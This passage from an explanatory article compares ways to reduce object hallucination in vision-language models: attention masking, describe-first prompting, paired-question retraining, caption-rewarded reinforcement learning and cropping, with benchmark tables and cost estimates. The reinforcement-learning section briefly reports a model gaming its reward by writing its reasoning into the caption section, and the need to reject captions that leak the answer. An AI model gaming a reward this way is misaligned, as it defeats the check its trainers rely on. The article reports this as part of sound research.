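The maps for absent objects help explain this. Parts of the image with clear content received 64% of the map's weight when the object was present but only 42% when it was absent, with the rest going to background. The lack of clear content there apparently makes it easier for the model to say "no". When the model wrongly said "yes" to an absent object, 57% of the weight was on parts with clear content, compared with 41% when it correctly said "no". A mask that preserves the most eye-catching objects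 could therefore be harmful for questions about absent objects.

Zhao and colleagues also tested how much the location matters. In image captioning, where no question names an object, VGA starts from a map of all content-rich areas and then moves away from whatever the model has already described. The team reversed the starting map so that it favoured the areas with the least content:

| Version | CHAIR_i (%) | Captions with a hallucinated object (%) |
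|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 13.9 | 52.2 |
| VGA | 8.2 | 29.8 |
| VGA with the starting map reversed | 8.6 | 30.6 |

The reversed map kept more than 90% of the improvement on both measures. So in captioning, most of the benefit seems to come from the extra attention to the image or the adjustments along the way, and very little from starting in the right place. This is a reason to be cautious about any masking method that hasn't been compared with a deliberately wrong map.

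Location seems to matter somewhat more for direct questions, but the evidence is less clear. When the object was present and VGA's map hardly overlapped with it, the model still answered 88.5% of questions correctly, compared with 87.1% when VGA spread the extra attention evenly. The researchers suggest that a map can miss the object's location in the picture and still highlight the tokens that carry its features. However, their overlap score may have misclassified some good maps. If the map adds up to 1, as in the formula above, an object covering *n* patches can score at most 2/(*n* + 1). An object that fills more than about a third of LLaVA's 576 patches would then count as badly located even with a perfect map.

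VGA also fails when the visual tokens don't encode the object. For objects that the model wrongly classified as absent, the average overlap was 0.0006, compared with 0.0475 for those it recognised. If the encoder has lost the handwriting on the café's note, no visual token will identify it, and giving its patches more attention won't recover the words.

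## How do the two methods compare with retraining and with zooming in?

On LLaVA-1.6 7B, where they can be compared directly, retraining did much better than either method. CGR gained seven of MMVU's 893 question pairs and VAR gained four, while further training on paired questions gained 35. Zooming in addresses a different problem, because it gives the model detail that it would not otherwise receive.

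### Training on paired questions

Liu, Liang and colleagues built their training set, MMVU-Train, by having GPT-4o write questions about photographs from MSCOCO. GPT-4o first identifies what the image shows, under headings much like CGR's. It then writes a positive question and a negative one that contradicts it, with the right answers. The negative question might change one digit of a number in the photograph, or ask about a similar-looking object that isn't there. GPT-4o completes both steps in a single reply without writing out what it extracted, and the unsuccessful Instruction prompt asked LLaVA-1.6 to work the same way.

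The team then used a keyword search to remove conversations with uncertain answers or redundant phrases. This search can't catch mistakes that GPT-4o stated confidently, so some of the 112,000 paired samples probably contain false statements about their photographs.

Early trials by Liu, Liang and colleagues showed that the way negative questions are added matters. A small model trained on 24,000 ordinary samples got 82 of 300 test pairs right. Appending negative questions to the existing conversations lowered that number to 64, while mixing them in raised it to 94. Demanding a fixed number of questions of each type also produced nonsensical ones, such as questions about text in images that had none.

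The type of data mattered more than the amount. LRV, an older set of 340,000 samples, includes negative questions but doesn't pair them with positive ones. The small model's robustness accuracy was 30.0% after training on LRV, 43.3% with 48,000 samples from MMVU-Train and 45.7% with all 112,000. But MMVU-Train's questions also use many of the same tricks as the test, which gives it an advantage.

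The team then trained five existing models. The last two columns convert their scores into pairs, as before:

| Model | RA (%) | Gain (points) | Both questions right | Positive question right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILA1.5 13B | 25.76 → 37.74 | 11.98 | 230 → 337 | 610 → 613 |
| InternVL2 8B | 49.72 → 58.01 | 8.29 | 444 → 518 | 640 → 691 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 47.14 → 51.06 | 3.92 | 421 → 456 | 640 → 600 |
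| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 60.58 → 63.49 | 2.91 | 541 → 567 | 749 → 718 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 51.62 → 53.64 | 2.02 | 461 → 479 | 653 → 660 |

LLaVA-1.6's gain of 35 pairs is five times CGR's. By McNemar's test, it is statistically significant unless training changed the results of more than about 300 pairs. Phi-3.5-Vision's gain of 18 pairs is less certain, because it loses significance if training changed more than about 75.

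The fall in LLaVA-1.6's misleading rate from 34.22% to 24.00% overstates its improvement. After training, the model was misled on 75 fewer pairs, but it also answered 40 fewer positive questions correctly. LLaVA-OneVision answered 31 fewer correctly. Perhaps the training made both models more likely to reject any premise, including true ones. The other three models didn't get worse at positive questions, so the training doesn't necessarily cause this decline.

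### Training a model to describe first

Another kind of training turns describing the image into a habit. In reinforcement learning, a model answers the same question several times, a program scores each answer, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A common version called GRPO compares each answer's reward *R* with the rewards of the other answers in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

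If two of four answers are right and the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The right answers then get +1 and the wrong ones get −1.

A reward for the final answer alone also encourages lucky guesses. Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Visionary-R1*, found that a 3B model trained this way wrote short, uninformative reasoning that was good enough for easy questions but failed on harder ones. They therefore required it to write a caption before reasoning, and rewarded useful captions:

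$$R = r_{\text{answer}} + r_{\text{format}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{caption}}$$

The caption reward is 1 if the language part of the model can answer the question from the caption alone. To stop the model from putting the answer in the caption, the check rejects captions that contain reasoning or conclusions.

They added the parts one at a time to Qwen2.5-VL-3B. For the first two tests they trained it on questions about charts, and for the other two on questions about everyday scenes:

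| Version | MathVista (%) | MathVision (%) | MMStar (%) | MMBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.5 | 19.1 | 52.4 | 82.1 |
| Answer and format rewards | 59.0 | 18.2 | 54.2 | 82.6 |
| Caption required | 62.6 | 20.9 | 60.4 | 85.5 |
| Caption required and rewarded | 64.6 | 22.7 | 62.9 | 87.6 |

Requiring a caption added 3.9 points on average, and rewarding it added another 2.1. However, the full method also needed a change to the penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour. With the usual fixed penalty, the model scored 60.9% on MathVista, lower than before training. With a weaker fixed penalty, it wrote its reasoning in the caption section and left the reasoning section empty. Gradually relaxing the penalty solved both problems.

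These benchmarks test mathematics and general visual reasoning, so their scores are weak evidence about hallucination. *Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes HallusionBench, the set of difficult yes/no questions mentioned earlier. The model first writes a description, its reasoning and an answer. It then tries to answer again from the question and the description alone, and training rewards the description if this second answer is right. This reward is separate from the one for the first answer, so a good description can be rewarded even when the first answer is wrong.

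They compared this with rewarding only the answer, using the same 47,000 training examples:

| Model | HallusionBench before training (%) | Answer reward only (%) | Description reward added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 27.1 | 67.4 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.7 | 66.6 | 68.9 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 71.9 | 74.3 | 75.6 |

The description reward added 0.9 to 2.3 points. The much larger gain for the 3B model came from ordinary reinforcement learning, and it is hard to interpret because the untrained model scored only 27.1%. Guessing on yes/no questions should score around 50%, so this score suggests that the untrained model often failed to give a usable answer. The model from *Visionary-R1* scored 26.7% in the same comparison, perhaps for the same reason.

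Li, Yu and colleagues also measured how often a model answered correctly even though its description didn't contain enough information. If the reward made answers depend more on the description, this rate should fall. For the 7B Qwen model, the rate averaged 8.7% across the seven benchmarks both with and without the reward.

Both training methods show the model the question before it writes the description, so they lack CGR's protection against false premises. Neither team tested its model on MMVU.

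Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, give a reason to expect limited gains from this kind of training. They gave four models image descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and measured what share of each model's errors this corrected on each of 17 benchmarks. Reinforcement learning helped less on benchmarks where these descriptions corrected a larger share of the errors. Giving more weight to the description reward from *Vision-SR1* didn't reliably change this.

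Their alternative trains attention directly. It takes the best of several responses to the same question and teaches the model to spread its attention over the image in the same way when producing the other responses as it did for the best one. This is the closest trained counterpart to VAR, and it improved results at two model sizes on seven benchmarks.

One of their preliminary checks is also relevant to CGR. The four models described each image without seeing the question, then answered from the description alone. On average, they scored only 0.1 to 3.4 points lower than when they answered from the image, so their descriptions kept most of the image information they could use.

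### What zooming in adds

Suppose a 1,344-by-1,344-pixel photograph contains a street sign 56 pixels wide. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels, so the sign becomes 14 pixels wide, the width of a single patch. Cropping a 168-pixel square around the sign and enlarging it to 336 pixels makes the sign 112 pixels wide, or eight patches. The encoder then receives the detail from all 56 original pixels across the sign, rather than a version reduced to 14. VAR can change the sign's brightness, but the sign is still one patch wide.

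Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, measured the effect on TextVQA. They cropped the image around the answer, using regions that people had marked, and gave the model both the crop and the original:

| Share of the image covered by the answer | LLaVA-1.5 7B (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5% | 39.4 → 70.0 | 65.8 → 75.6 |
| 0.5% to 5% | 47.7 → 65.4 | 72.8 → 81.3 |
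| 5% or more | 50.7 → 57.0 | 69.2 → 71.7 |

Cropping raised LLaVA's score by about 31 points on the smallest text and six on the largest. A crop also shows the model where to look, which may explain some of the gain on large text, but the difference between the two gains fits a lack of detail much better than trouble finding the text.

The automatic cropping method needs no training and uses the model's own attention to find the region to crop. Like CARVE, it divides the attention map for the question by the map for a general instruction. It then slides windows of several sizes over the result and picks one that stands out from its surroundings. With this method, LLaVA-1.5 7B improved from 47.8% to 55.2% on TextVQA, about half the gain from human crops, and from 85.3% to 87.3% on POPE.

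On V*, the test of small details in large photographs, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 62.3%. Most of this gain required splitting the photograph into blocks before making the attention map. Without that step, accuracy reached only 47.6%, because shrinking the whole photograph could erase the object before the model could find it. VAR's map has the same limitation when the model shrinks the image.

Cropping does little for questions about counting and relationships. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues think this is because their method crops only one region. Keeping the original image alongside the crop preserves the rest of the scene but adds no detail to it. Processing the whole image at a higher resolution would add detail everywhere but require much more computation. Doubling the width and height of the input creates four times as many patches and 16 times as many attention scores between them,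 while adding one crop only doubles the number of patches.

### Models that decide when to zoom

Some models, such as OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, can now crop and enlarge parts of an image while they reason. This avoids a problem that *LookWise* (2026) identifies in most training-free methods. They crop every image, and on simple questions the extra crop wastes computation and can lead the model to a wrong answer.

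*LookWise* identifies the questions that need a crop by checking whether the crop makes the model more confident. But a more confident answer can still be wrong. In the invented example of the café door, a close-up of the credit card stickers might make a model more confident that customers can pay by card, while a close-up of the handwritten note would correct the mistake.

A model that chooses its own crops also has to detect bad ones. According to *Think, Look, and Revise* (2026), earlier tool-using models tended to accept flawed results from their tools. The paper trains a model to check each result and adjust the region if necessary. A reward for successful corrections raised accuracy on MMVP, the benchmark of easily confused image pairs, from 62.9% to 67.3%. A further reward for locating objects correctly added only 1.3 points on counting. This approach combines zooming with retraining,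 so it requires the ability to change the model's weights.

### What each option costs

CGR and VAR each add a call to the model, but CGR's takes much longer. VAR makes its map in a single pass over the image and question, while CGR's first call generates a whole description one token at a time. For comparison, the automatic crop added about 1.2 seconds on a GPU where LLaVA-1.5 took 0.17 seconds per answer token. That is enough time to generate about seven tokens, and a description may have 200.

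However, CGR's description doesn't depend on the question, so someone asking 20 questions about one document could generate the description once and reuse it. VAR needs a new map for each question.

Access is a bigger obstacle for VAR. Companies that offer models only through an online interface generally don't provide attention weights. Open models do, but extracting the weights can take a lot of memory. Liu, Chen and colleagues ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte graphics processor with the 7B and 8B versions of LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5.

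A rough calculation shows where the memory goes. Fast attention software never stores the full table of weights between tokens, but reading out the weights requires it. For 2,880 visual tokens, 32 heads and two bytes per weight, one layer takes:

$$2{,}880^2 \times 32 \times 2 \approx 0.53 \text{ gigabytes}$$

All 32 layers of a typical 7B model would take about 17 gigabytes, in addition to about 14 for the model's weights. That should still fit. Liu, Chen and colleagues describe the problem as a memory leak, so better software might fix it. VAR uses only the final layer, so a purpose-built version would need little extra memory.

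| Option | Cost in advance | Extra cost per question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGR | None | A long description, reusable for the same image, and a second call | Ordinary use of the model |
| VAR | None | One pass for the map, and a second call | Attention weights |
| Automatic cropping | None, or a small test to choose a layer | One or two passes, and the crop's visual tokens | Attention weights |
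| Training on MMVU-Train | Generating the data and training | None | Model weights |
| Training to describe first | Roughly 1,000 to 1,500 processor-hours for a 3B or 7B model | A description in every answer | Model weights |

The higher training estimate comes from *Visionary-R1*, which used about 1,500 hours on high-end graphics processors for its 3B model. The lower estimate comes from *Vision-SR1*, where 20 training steps for a 7B model took 13 hours on eight processors. At the same speed, the full 200 steps would take 1,040 processor-hours. Rewarding only the answer would take about a fifth less time.

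Someone using an ordinary chatbot can therefore try CGR by asking for a description of the image before asking the question. Cropping the image by hand is just as easy and is the better choice when the problem is small text. A developer who pays for access to a closed model can automate both.

VAR is practical mainly for people who run an open model themselves. A developer could also make the map with a small open model and send the altered image to a closed one, as Yu and colleagues did with GPT-4V. Retraining makes most sense for an organisation that controls a model and expects to answer many questions with it, since training on MMVU-Train adds no computation to each answer.

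### Do newer models still need help?

False premises still cause many errors in recent models. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench*, tested ten models with questions about 258 photographs. For each photograph, they chose an object that was present and a similar-looking one that was absent, such as a newspaper and a magazine. The average results were:

| Kind of question | Example | Accuracy (%) |
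|---|---|---|
| Object present | Is there a newspaper? | 97.4 |
| Similar object, absent | Is there a magazine? | 77.8 |
| False premise about an unrelated object | Is the television to the left of the newspaper? | 72.8 |
| False premise about a similar object | Is the magazine to the left of the newspaper? | 43.5 |

The models almost always recognised the newspaper, but more than half the time they accepted a question about a magazine that wasn't there. The best model, Qwen3.5-Plus, rejected the false premise 74.8% of the time, though it may have had an advantage because Wang and colleagues also used it to choose the objects. Reasoning before answering made all five models tested in that mode worse on these questions.

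None of the ten models came from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Other tests that included such models also found many errors. On *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026), which asks about objects across several images, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.4% and GPT-5 scored 63.1%, compared with an average of 36.1% for 29 models.

*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* gives overall scores of 26.0 for GPT-5, 25.8 for GPT-5.1, 27.7 for GPT-5.2 and 32.2 for Gemini 3 Pro. These are probably error rates, because the much smaller GPT-5 nano scores higher, at 35.3. If so, hallucination didn't decline between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Newer models have since replaced these models, so the scores don't show how common hallucination is in the best models of late 2026.

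The three tests of CGR and VAR described earlier used older or smaller models. The most recent was the 2026 study of text converted into images, which included Qwen3-VL 8B. That model was also tested on the newspaper-and-magazine questions, where it rejected 58.1% of the false premises about similar objects. Running CGR on the same questions would take little work and would be informative, because the model would describe the newspaper before it received the question mentioning a magazine.
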